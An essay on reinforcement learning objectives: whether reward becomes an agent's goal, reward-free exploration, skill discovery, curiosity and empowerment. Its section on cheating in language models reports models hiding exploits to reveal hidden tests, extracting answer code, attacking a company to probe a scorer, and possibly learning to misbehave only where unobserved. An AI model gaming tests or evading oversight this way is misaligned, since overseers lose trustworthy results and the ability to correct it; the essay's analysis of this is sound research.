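θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the agent's network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. The return G and a small constant α determine how far to move. The mail robot's direct walk to the mail room has a return of 0.729, so its moves are strengthened more than those of the detour, which has a return of 0.59.

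This rule's inputs are a room number and a battery level, and nothing in it gives the robot a desire for reward. If the office manager stopped computing the reward after training, the robot would walk to the mail room as before.

An agent that can think is a harder case, and Turner uses the example of a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens whatever led up to the bite, such as the thoughts "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought too. But most people weren't thinking that, and reward doesn't create thoughts about reward by itself.

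Turner then imagines an AI that learns to put away trash because a person presses a reward button whenever it does. Later it becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but all its past rewards strengthened decisions about trash. It can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons, and that less trash would then get put away, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

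Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, because it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching goals. Evolution is again an example, since it selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

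Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning rules arrive at the best policy for a reward, but Turner points out that they depend on conditions such as trying every action in every situation. Under those conditions, a person would learn to cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real people can decline to try cocaine, and a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

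Turner concludes that designers should treat reward as a schedule for strengthening behaviour, not as a description of what they want. This conflicts less than it seems to with the theorems about the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues showed when a reward can rank policies as a person does. Turner argues that training need not produce the top-ranked policy, or even one that aims to rank highly.

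### When agents do come to seek reward

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner accepts that such agents are possible and that some people are a bit like this. The dispute is over how likely training is to produce them.

Critics have a good reply to the argument about selection. An agent that thinks about trash and one that thinks about reward do equally well only if the reward tracks the trash perfectly. Otherwise, an agent that understands how its reward works can earn more by pursuing the reward than by doing the task, and training will favour it. Ngo and colleagues describe how this could happen when the reward comes from human judgement. An agent that knows what its supervisors notice could behave well most of the time and exploit their mistakes only where it expects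 them not to look. When they penalised the misbehaviour they caught, it would learn which kinds go unnoticed. Such reward hacking pushes the agent towards acquiring a particular goal, so the two gaps are less independent in practice than in theory.

Another weakness of Turner's argument is its scope, which a note added in 2023 limits to methods like REINFORCE that learn without a model of the world. Critics answer that even such a method can build a network that plans internally and may aim at reward. Language models are also a problem for the argument. Turner's trash robot learned about reward only after it had come to care about trash, but a language model has read about reward, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. This is now the most important case, and Turner says in the essay that it isn't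 analysed there.

*Physics of RL* (2026) takes up the question with a simple mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on habits suited to that task. Say that it reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts and succeeds with probability S when it does, and with probability L otherwise. Its average success is

pS + (1 − p)L

Training therefore raises p when S is larger than L and lowers p when S is smaller. But S and L also grow with practice. If p starts at 1%, S at 0.6 and L at 0.5, training favors reward-seeking at first, but the habits get 99% of the practice, so L may overtake S before p has grown much. On a single task, training can end up favoring either reward-seeking or the habits.

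Habits that suit one maze are useless for writing a sonnet, but working out what a grader rewards may help with both. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as habits do, and gives an advantage on average, then more varied training makes it more likely to prevail over them, even if it is very rare at first. This is a hypothesis from a model whose assumptions the essay calls unrealistic. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the agent do it by reasoning about reward. But the essay adds that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in real training without anyone aiming for it.

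I think this result and CoinRun's can both be right, even though variety fixed the problem in CoinRun. Variety rules out anything that coincides with reward in only some tasks. Moving the coin around meant that reaching the wall no longer reliably earned reward, while reaching the coin still did. Across thousands of unrelated tasks, almost nothing coincides with reward every time except the reward itself and the process that assigns it.

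### Cheating in language models

When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

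The measurement depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the time horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals partly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

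All three calculations used the same model behavior and differed only in which results the evaluator counted as good. A developer makes the same kind of decision in training. If the developer's automatic scorer counts an exploit as a success, the learning rule will reinforce the exploit.

METR's results can't establish whether this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a misspecified reward during training from *task gaming*, in which a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. METR observed task gaming, which a model might do because it learned to in training, but METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat.

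Cheating also doesn't show that a model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A model that fakes its way past a test might be pursuing the reward, a good score, or just the end of the task, and the transcript could look much the same in each case. Some behaviour does seem directed at the scoring itself. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

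Cheating may also be linked to other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic investigated this link in work from November 2025, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes it under the name "emergent misalignment".

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ngo and colleagues' point about penalties applies here too, because developers could see the same behavior whether or not they had removed the bad goal.

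### Stating an objective and finding one

An agent trained on a stated objective could acquire any of many goals, and which one it acquires depends partly on what it was inclined to do before training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine the solution it settles on. Two models could train on the same reward, score equally well, and have different reasons for what they do.

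The choice between stating an agent's purpose and letting it find one is less stark than it seems. The CoinRun designers stated a sound objective, but the agent received only images and an occasional reward of 10, from which it learned a goal of its own. Although the designers decided which outcomes were better, the agent's learning rule and the layout of the levels determined which goal it learned.

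Moving the coin in 2% of the levels changed what the agent pursued, even though the reward function stayed the same. The choice of training levels was therefore part of the stated objective. Similarly, an office manager who wants her letters delivered to the mail room wherever it is can't convey this through the reward alone. She also has to move the mail room during training.

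## What can an agent learn before it has an objective?

An office manager who has watched a robot learn the wrong goal might let the robot learn about the building before giving it a reward. Much of what it needs to know, such as which door leads where and how far it can travel on a full battery, is the same whether the reward comes from her, the caretaker or the technician.

### Exploring without a reward

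Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a precise problem. The agent first explores without reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records which state followed each action. Then exploration stops, the agent receives a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from its record alone. The reward may be any function, including one chosen to exploit gaps in the record. Jin and colleagues had in mind designers who repeatedly rewrite a reward until the behaviour looks right, and who would otherwise have to collect new data each time.

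The agent explores by giving itself temporary rewards. For every state and every step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds policies that get there. The agent then follows randomly chosen policies from this set and counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. It uses these counts to estimate transition probabilities, and plans with them once it receives the real reward. It can ignore a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, because such a state adds almost nothing to any policy's average return.

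With high probability, the resulting policy comes within a chosen margin ε of the best possible expected return. This holds for all reward functions at once, so people can keep asking for new policies without sending the agent out again. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the length of the episodes, the number of episodes the agent needs is

S²A/ε²

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a single reward known from the start, the figure is SA/ε². Doubling the number of states therefore doubles the cost of serving one reward and quadruples the cost of serving them all. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the second factor of S. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how the cost depends on episode length. If the environment's rules may differ from step to step, it grows as S²AH³/ε²,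 and earlier algorithms already achieve this.

The mail robot has at most 90 working states, so preparing for every reward could take about 90 times as much exploration as preparing for one. This is a worst case, in which actions have uncertain results. If each action were known to always have the same effect in a given state, the robot would only have to try each of its 450 combinations of state and action once.

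### Why every reward costs more than one

Suppose the floor in one room is so slippery that a move east could land the robot in any of a hundred rooms, with nearly equal odds. If the robot knows the reward in advance, it only has to estimate the average reward that follows the move, and the number of tries this takes doesn't depend on the number of rooms. To prepare for every possible reward, it has to estimate all hundred probabilities. If it slightly overestimates the odds of reaching certain rooms, and a later reward covers exactly those rooms, the small errors add up. The number of tries it needs therefore grows with the number of rooms.

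That accounts for one extra factor of S in a single slippery room. The proof by Jin and colleagues puts many such rooms at the ends of a branching corridor. A later reward can make any one of them worth visiting, so the agent must study them all beforehand.

An agent needs much less exploration to prepare for a shorter list of possible rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an earlier algorithm could prepare for N rewards with an amount of exploration that grows only with the logarithm of N. This roughly explains why preparing for every possible reward takes so much more. If each of 90 states can be worth either 0 or 1, there are 2⁹⁰ possible rewards, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 90. Ridel and Cohen show the same reduction for a moderately sized class of rewards fixed in advance, where the exploration needed falls back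 to a single factor of S.

The penalty also depends on how the environment is structured. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports no such penalty for linear Markov decision processes, in which a known set of features determines both the reward and how the state changes. Those features, though, already limit what the reward can depend on.

### Learning skills that nobody asked for

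A robot with a camera has far too many states to count, so researchers often have it learn a limited set of skills instead of a complete model. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, define a skill as a policy with a label attached. At the start of each episode the agent draws a label Z at random, and it acts on that label until the episode ends. Training increases

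I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

S stands for the state and A for the action. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. The first term is large when an onlooker could tell from the robot's state which skill it is using. The other two favour actions that are as random as possible and don't reveal the skill. A robot arm that squeezes a cup harder without moving it has therefore not learned a second skill. A skill that acts randomly can stay recognisable only if it keeps to states far from those the other skills visit, so the skills spread out.

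The agent can't calculate the first term exactly, so a second network, a classifier, learns to guess the label from the state. The agent's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label in the first place. With four equally likely skills, a state that makes the classifier certain of the right one earns 1.39. A state that tells it nothing earns 0, and one that leaves only a 5% probability on the right label costs the agent 1.61.

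Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on simulated bodies. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On some standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

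In that last result, somebody had to use the task's reward afterwards to find out which skill had solved the task. Fine-tuning the best skill was also faster than learning from scratch on all three bodies, but the comparison leaves out the steps the agent took to acquire its skills. Leaving them out is fair if the same skills serve many tasks, or if rewards are hard to obtain but steps are not.

The agent did have a training objective, which people had written. It received states and a reward computed from them, and its designers had chosen to reward recognisable behaviour. Running and falling over counted equally under that rule, as long as the classifier could tell them apart.

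### Which skills it can find

Three years later, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine worked out how many tasks such skills can cover in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world of three rooms, a policy is then three numbers that add up to 1, or a point in a triangle. Walls and one-way doors put some points out of reach, and the remaining points form a polygon.

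If rewards depend only on the state, a policy's return is the reward in each state multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there, summed over all states. For any reward, at least one of the best policies is therefore at a corner of the set of achievable shares, and every corner is best for some reward. Training for mutual information pushes each skill as far as possible from the average of all the skills, so the skills also end up at corners, and each is optimal for some task.

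However, the method doesn't find all the corners. At the optimum, every skill is equally far from the average, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, so each skill puts one condition on where the average lies. The average has S − 1 numbers free to vary, and the shared distance is one more, so apart from special coincidences there can be at most S different skills. The shape can have up to A to the power S corners. For the mail robot, the limits are 90 skills and about 8 × 10⁶² corners. Adding more labels only produces copies of the same skills. In one example with three states, the method finds only two skills.

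So an agent that picks the best of its skills will often do worse than it could. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the skills is the best starting point for learning if the reward is the worst case. But they assume an idealised learner that can directly adjust the share of time it spends in each state, without having to discover which actions would change it.

*The Geometry of Empowerment*, a study by Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) of how much control an agent has over its future, gives a sharper result on choosing among skills. They draw the reward in each state at random around zero, treating all states alike, and let the agent choose a skill after seeing the rewards. On their scale, the best skill then earns on average at least about half the mutual information between skills and states. This is only a minimum, and a set of skills with more mutual information can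 still earn less than another set.

The guarantee also fails if the rewards vary mainly in ways that the skills don't control. For example, a robot's skills might take it to different rooms, while every reward it could receive depends on the noise it makes. The mutual information between its skills and the rooms it reaches could be high, but the robot would gain almost nothing by choosing among those skills.

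### Accepting a reward afterwards

Successor features let an agent work out a policy's value under a new reward without running the policy again. In the simplest version, the agent stores how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits counting less. For example, ignoring its battery, the mail robot might have a policy that goes from the charger to the mail room and stays there. With γ at 0.9, the three rooms on the way count for 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the mail room counts for 7.29.

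Now the office manager announces her reward. Each step in the mail room is worth 1, but entering the first room on the route subtracts 2 because people are meeting there. The policy's value is 7.29 − 2, or 5.29. A stored policy that takes the other route is worth 7.29, and the robot can switch to it before moving. In larger worlds, the agent counts features instead of rooms, such as time spent on carpet or near people, and can evaluate any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. It still needs a good stored policy, and it can't evaluate a reward for anything its features don't record.

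Forward-backward representations work on the same principle but also supply the policies. The agent learns two networks, F and B. F takes a situation, an action and a code z that selects a policy, and B takes a state the agent might reach later. Each network outputs a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products approximates how often the policy will visit that state. When the agent is given a reward function, it multiplies B's output for each recorded state by the reward there, and the average of the results is the code of the policy to follow. The lists are much shorter than a full table of states, so they lose some detail, and two reward functions that differ only in the lost detail get the same policy.

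Training on these codes may not be entirely free of rewards. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) describes forward-backward methods as learning from interactions without reward and able to construct policies for rewards specified later, but notes that the codes they practise on already stand for rewards or goal states. It uses the term "goal-agnostic" only for methods that practise on arbitrary directions in an abstract space. With either kind of method, the agent does not learn during training which reward somebody will eventually want.

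Researchers have begun to set up the same two phases for language models. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026), a system studies a software environment on a fixed budget, before seeing any of the tasks, and produces a modified copy of it. The language model that later does the tasks is unchanged, so any benefit from the studying has to be stored in the modified copy.

### Practising every goal equally

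An agent can also prepare by practising goals it picks for itself. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) hid the reward in three simple environments and had the agent choose an observation to reach in each episode. It chose at random, favoured places it had seldom visited, or favoured goals it reached with moderate success. It also learned from failures, since an episode that misses its goal still shows how to reach the places the agent passed through. The researchers compared this agent with an ordinary one that received the reward.

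- In Cliff Walking, a small grid with a drop along one side, the agent found the best route slightly sooner than the ordinary one, although it fell off more often early on.
- In Frozen Lake, where moves often slip sideways, it took two to three times as long to reach a similar score, except when it favoured goals of middling difficulty. In that case it kept practising goals that it already reached as often as the ice allowed.
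- In a version of Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way up one of two hills. The agent reached the top of the harder hill only now and then, and the ordinary agent got there in just two runs out of eight.

In the last two environments, the agent's average success over all goals stabilized or slowly rose, while its success at any particular goal swung widely. In their summary, Åström and colleagues attribute this to the agent valuing no goal above another, but in their detailed results they leave open whether forgetting or the environment's randomness caused it. Mountain Car has no randomness of that kind, which suggests forgetting or some other instability in training.

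Valuing all goals equally can't be the whole explanation, because the agent in Cliff Walking did that too and learned all the reachable goals at about the same time. More likely, equal valuation removes the correction that a single reward provides whenever the rewarded behaviour gets worse. When one network serves many goals, practice on one can worsen performance on another. Here no goal mattered more than the others, so a gain on one could make up for a loss on another.

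The Mountain Car test exposed another difficulty. The agent had practised reaching exact combinations of position and speed, but the task was to reach the hilltop at any speed. Only somebody who knew the task could have seen this mismatch.

### What counts as worth knowing

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) take this difficulty much further in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a given list of states and adds a reward. They argue that for people and animals the two arise together, because a goal determines which differences between situations matter. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there are equivalent, but once you also want coffee on the way, it matters which routes pass a café.

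The mail robot can learn without a purpose only in a limited sense, because somebody decided that it would observe its room and battery level and not, say, the noise of its wheels. If the manager later asks for quiet deliveries, the robot's record won't help, however thoroughly it explored. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues covers every reward that can be written in terms of the listed states, but whoever chose those states had some idea of what might matter. Within that list, the robot's knowledge of where each action leads doesn't depend on any one goal.

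Even proposals that focus on the agent's own knowledge rather than on tasks still filter what the agent keeps. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that an agent should maintain a library of knowledge that it can adapt in many controllable ways, to prepare for unforeseen tasks. In their example, the agent learns short programs for playing melodies, and a new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful in some task.

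### Why exploration can't produce a preference

However much the robot learns about the building, one thing doesn't follow from it. A policy's expected return is a sum over states, in which the reward r(s) counts according to how often the policy visits the state, d(s). If the sign of every reward is reversed, the return changes sign as well. Averaged over a reward and its negative, any policy therefore scores

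½ Σ d(s) r(s) + ½ Σ d(s) (−r(s)) = 0

The same holds for any collection of rewards in which each one is as likely as its negative. Every policy averages 0, so none is better than another. The robot can improve its estimates of d(s) by exploring without a purpose, but each reward and its negative cancel whatever d(s) is, so better estimates don't give it a reason to prefer one policy over another.

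The skills studied by Ji and colleagues are still worth having, because their agent chooses among them after it has seen the reward. Suppose one end of a building, north or south with equal probability, gives a reward of +1 and the other gives −1. A robot that commits to either end beforehand averages 0, while one that can reach both and waits to learn which has the +1 gets 1 every time. The second robot also has a reason to wait in the middle room, which is at most two moves from any other room, but only if somebody will give it a reward later.

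In practice, people don't hold opposite goals equally often. Many people want their letters delivered, and hardly anyone wants them burned. A robot that knew this could prefer some policies before it got any instructions, but it would have learned this from people or from its designer, because the rooms and corridors are the same whichever outcome people want.

A designer can also influence the agent's behavior without meaning to. Suppose she assumes only that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and treats each reward r as being as likely as 1 − r. Every step then earns a reward of ½ on average, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every reward in the mail task. The robot keeps itself charged, and an onlooker might conclude that it had discovered a wish to survive. If she had assumed rewards between −1 and 0, the same robot would do best to drain its battery as fast as possible.

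## Do curiosity, empowerment and self-set goals amount to finding a purpose?

A designer who doesn't know what people will want can still give the robot something to maximise in the meantime. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes from its own learning, predictions or control, rather than from success at an outside task. The reward for recognisable skills in the last section was intrinsic. Designers mostly use intrinsic rewards to supplement an outside reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the usual formula as the outside reward plus a weight times the intrinsic reward. If the outside reward is always zero, only the intrinsic reward directs the agent's learning.

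### Curiosity as prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own mistakes. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the distance between the prediction ŝ and the observation s that follows:

r = ‖ŝ − s‖

As the agent learns about a place, its prediction errors there shrink and its reward falls, so it gets more reward by going somewhere less familiar. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent with no outside reward got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game, and two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep rallies going. A likely reason is that losing sends a player back to an opening it already predicts well.

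The method fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. Suppose one of the mail robot's nine rooms has a screen that shows heads or tails at random on every step. If the robot codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is ½, which is wrong by ½ every time. Its errors in the other rooms fall to zero, so the screen becomes its only source of reward and the robot stays in that room for good.

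Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, and proposes that the agent predict only the features of the world that matter to it or that it can affect. This solves the problem for leaves, but not for a television with a remote control, because the agent's own button presses produce the noise. When the *Large-Scale Study* put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although after a very long time some agents still found the maze's reward consistently.

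### Curiosity as learning progress

Schmidhuber's second proposal, also from 1991, was to reward improvement:

r = error before learning − error after learning

The robot now earns nothing for a pattern it already knows, because there is no error left to remove. It also earns nothing on average for the random screen, because the error is ½ both before and after learning. It earns a reward only for things it doesn't know yet but can learn.

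Improvement is hard to measure, though. Say the robot predicts a 0.5 chance of heads, the screen shows heads, and the robot moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward 1, to 0.55. Its error on that same flip has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, but its error on the next flip will still average 0.5. A robot that measures its improvement on the example it has just learned from therefore gets a small reward even though it has not become better at predicting the next flip.

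This may partly explain a result in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). They built a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture, while in the other half the pixels are random on every visit. They let agents with different rewards explore for 35,000 steps, then tested how well each could predict the learnable half.

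| What the agent's reward is | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement on the example just learned | 2.94 |
| Nothing (the agent moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Error beyond what the agent expects to remain after learning | 1.86 |

An agent that guessed mid-grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the first agent learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The second escaped the noise but did worse than an agent with no curiosity, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to its reliance on a single noisy sample. The last row shows their own method, in which a second network learns how much error will remain in each cell after learning ends. They have tried it only in this grid, where moving at random is unusually effective because the grid is empty and an agent soon wanders into the learnable half.

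Hou and colleagues tested a similar method more widely. Their second network estimates the average error that the agent's model made before its latest update. In a version of Mountain Car, their agent visited 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and 67.0% after they added an action that produced random observations. For an agent that predicted only controllable features, coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Without the noise, however, four of the six rival methods visited more combinations than theirs.

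Even a perfect measure of learning progress doesn't show whether something is worth learning. A robot that could turn the pages of a telephone directory would make steady progress for months by memorizing the numbers, even if it had no use for them.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over what happens to it. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define it for a state s as

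E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, S′ is the state it reaches at the end of the sequence, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible sequences. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it does.

If each action has only one possible result, the empowerment of a state is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach from it. If we ignore the mail robot's battery and look one step ahead, the robot can move in four directions or stay put.

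- From the middle room it can reach five rooms, counting the one it is in, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.
- From a room in the middle of a side it can reach four, which gives 2 bits.
- From a corner it can reach only three, because walking into either wall has the same result as staying put. That gives 1.58 bits.

A robot that always moves to the neighbouring room with the most empowerment will go from a corner to a side, then to the middle, and stay there. From then on it will not visit the charger or the mail room, which are both in corners.

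Noise doesn't attract this robot, because a screen that its actions can't affect adds no empowerment. But if the robot could select any of 100 channels in one step and see the result, it would have 6.64 bits of empowerment in front of the television and would never leave. Whether it can control the television depends partly on the sensors and actions that a designer gave it.

Maximising empowerment sometimes produces behaviour an engineer would want, such as keeping a pendulum or a bicycle upright. A robot with a flat battery has no empowerment, so one that looked far enough ahead would also have a reason to recharge. But Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that the state with the most empowerment is often not the one people want the agent to reach. They therefore combine empowerment with a goal that a designer chooses and weights. In one of their grids, the shortest way to the goal led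 through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. When the goal had a low weight, the agent stopped at the entrance and didn't take the long way round either. With a slightly higher weight, it went one cell in and stopped. It got through only when the weight was much higher.

### A companion that depends on a player

A second agent can supply some of the aims that empowerment lacks. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion for the player of a computer game. Such characters usually follow scripts, which break down when the game changes. This one chooses the action with the highest expected value of

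0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment + 0.3 × its influence on what the player will observe

In one scene of a simple dungeon game, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion does best by shooting the enemy or stepping into the line of fire. The formula contains nothing about enemies or bodyguards. Guckelsberger and colleagues say that the companion's goal-directedness arises from its interaction with the player. The same companion would indeed act differently if the player were in different trouble.

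But the companion has no model of what the player wants. It protects the player's options, which usually helps but could get in the way of a player who wants to walk down a dead end to fetch treasure. The researchers also decided the order of the companion's duties beforehand, then experimented to find three weights that reflected it. They modified the plain formula because it didn't show clearly where to shoot when the player had too many health points to die within the two steps that the companion looks ahead. With a strongly negative weight for the player, the same formula would have described an enemy.

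### Goals that an agent sets for itself

Curiosity and empowerment give an agent no definite target, whereas an *autotelic* agent picks its own. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "end", and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey led by Cédric Colas, applies it to agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Such an agent needs a way to represent goals, select one and learn to achieve it. The mail robot could represent a goal as a room number, select the room where its success rate is changing fastest, and practise with a reward of 1 for getting there. The agents of Åström and colleagues, which chose an observation to aim for in each episode, were simple autotelic agents.

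An agent can only set itself goals that its goal representation can express. A robot whose goals are room numbers, for example, cannot set itself the goal of being quiet. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) recommends representing goals in language, because an agent can then combine phrases it knows into goals it has never had. From "carry the parcel" and "go to room five", it could form "carry the parcel to room five". The paper also describes agents that move from easy goals to harder ones until they have mastered every skill within reach. A rule that selects goals by progress then has nothing left to select. Such an agent treats each goal as an exercise, which it drops once it can do it reliably.

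Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, asked how an agent could get a representation of goals without a designer handing it one. For them a goal is a set of world states that the agent wants to bring about through its own actions, and that are all equally good to it. They argue that an agent can't learn goals from observations alone, since the statistics of a signal don't reveal any desire. It has to start from a reward. Their method, *Latent Goal Analysis*, rewrites the reward r for taking action a in situation c as

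r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

Here h(c) is the goal for situation c and f(a) is the outcome of action a, so the first term penalises the distance between them. The other two terms account for the rest of the reward. Rolf and Asada show that this form can approximate any continuous reward function to any desired accuracy.

Say an object is at position c, a robot moves its hand to position a, and the reward is 2ca − a². This equals −(c − a)² + c², so one can describe the robot's goal as putting its hand where the object is. But it also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² − ¾a², in which the goal is twice the object's position and the outcome is half the hand's position. The reward and the best action are the same in both versions, so the reward alone doesn't determine the goal. Rolf and Asada pick the version that keeps the leftover terms small.

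In their most interesting experiment, the researchers based the agent's reward on visual saliency, roughly how much something stands out in a camera image. From this reward, the agent learned to represent objects as goals and to detect its own hand, and it used both to learn to reach for things, although nobody had set reaching as a task. But the goals came from a reward that the researchers had chosen.

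### Twenty formulas in a simulated fly

Until recently, researchers compared the dozens of existing intrinsic rewards mainly by how useful they were for tasks. In October, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour produced by 20 of them with that of an animal in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained agents in a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body, with an intrinsic reward as the only learning signal. Some of the rewards were forms of curiosity, some encouraged varied observations, and the rest concerned control or skills. Every agent had the same body, type of network, arenas and amount of training.

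Ten times a second, each agent chose one of seven ready-made movements, so it didn't have to learn to walk. The movements were forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop and groom. After training, the researchers fixed each simulated fly's head in place over a ball in the dark, copying an earlier experiment in which biologists had recorded the brains of nine real flies. About 8 to 15 seconds before a real fly turned, activity in one small brain region gave some indication of whether it would go left or right.

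During the test, nine of the 20 agents either never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN, the skill-learning method from *Diversity is All You Need*, matched the flies most closely.

| How often one can predict the direction of a coming turn | Real flies | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| From brain or network activity | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| From current movement alone | 60.5% | 74.7% |

DIAYN was more predictable than the flies on both measures, but the ratio between the measures was almost the same for DIAYN and the flies, at about 1.1. DIAYN's skills also varied in how strongly they favoured left or right, as individual flies do. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's small brain may have room for only one way of exploring, and that evolution spreads different ways across the population.

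The suggestion is bold, given that it rests on nine flies and one type of behaviour. The comparison also favoured the agents. The researchers looked for predictive activity in seven different parts or combinations of parts of each network, but in only one region of the fly's brain. DIAYN kept the same skill for a whole 30-minute run, and the network received the skill's label as an input at every step, so some of its apparent foresight may just reflect which skill it was using. The labels don't explain everything, because an untrained network given the same schedule of labels showed a much narrower range of turning habits. But even if an agent resembles a fly, the fly may not be maximising what the agent maximises.

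The failures are as relevant to the question of purpose as the match. All 20 agents had the same body and arenas and could have received the same coupling signal. Only the reward formula made the difference between an agent that never turned and one that explored somewhat like a fly.

### Who supplied the direction?

That result supports the objection that a person wrote each of these formulas, and that a formula states an objective just as a reward for delivering mail does. The same person could as easily write a formula that minimises empowerment, and the robot would then settle in a corner.

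The history of the noisy television problem strengthens the objection. A robot that stares at static is doing what its formula rewards, yet *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking. A reward can be hacked only if it was meant to achieve something else. The designers wanted an agent that learns about its world, and they replaced prediction error with learning progress because it served that purpose better. Curiosity research therefore has an intended purpose and a training objective that can fail to serve it, like any other use of reward.

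Defenders of intrinsic rewards can reply that a general formula yields particular goals that nobody chose. The definition of empowerment doesn't mention rooms, yet the robot heads for the middle one, and it would head somewhere else if the walls were different. Likewise, nobody told the Pong players to rally or the companion to act as a bodyguard. A designer can write an empowerment formula knowing hardly anything about the building, but has to know that there is a mail room to write the goal "enter the mail room".

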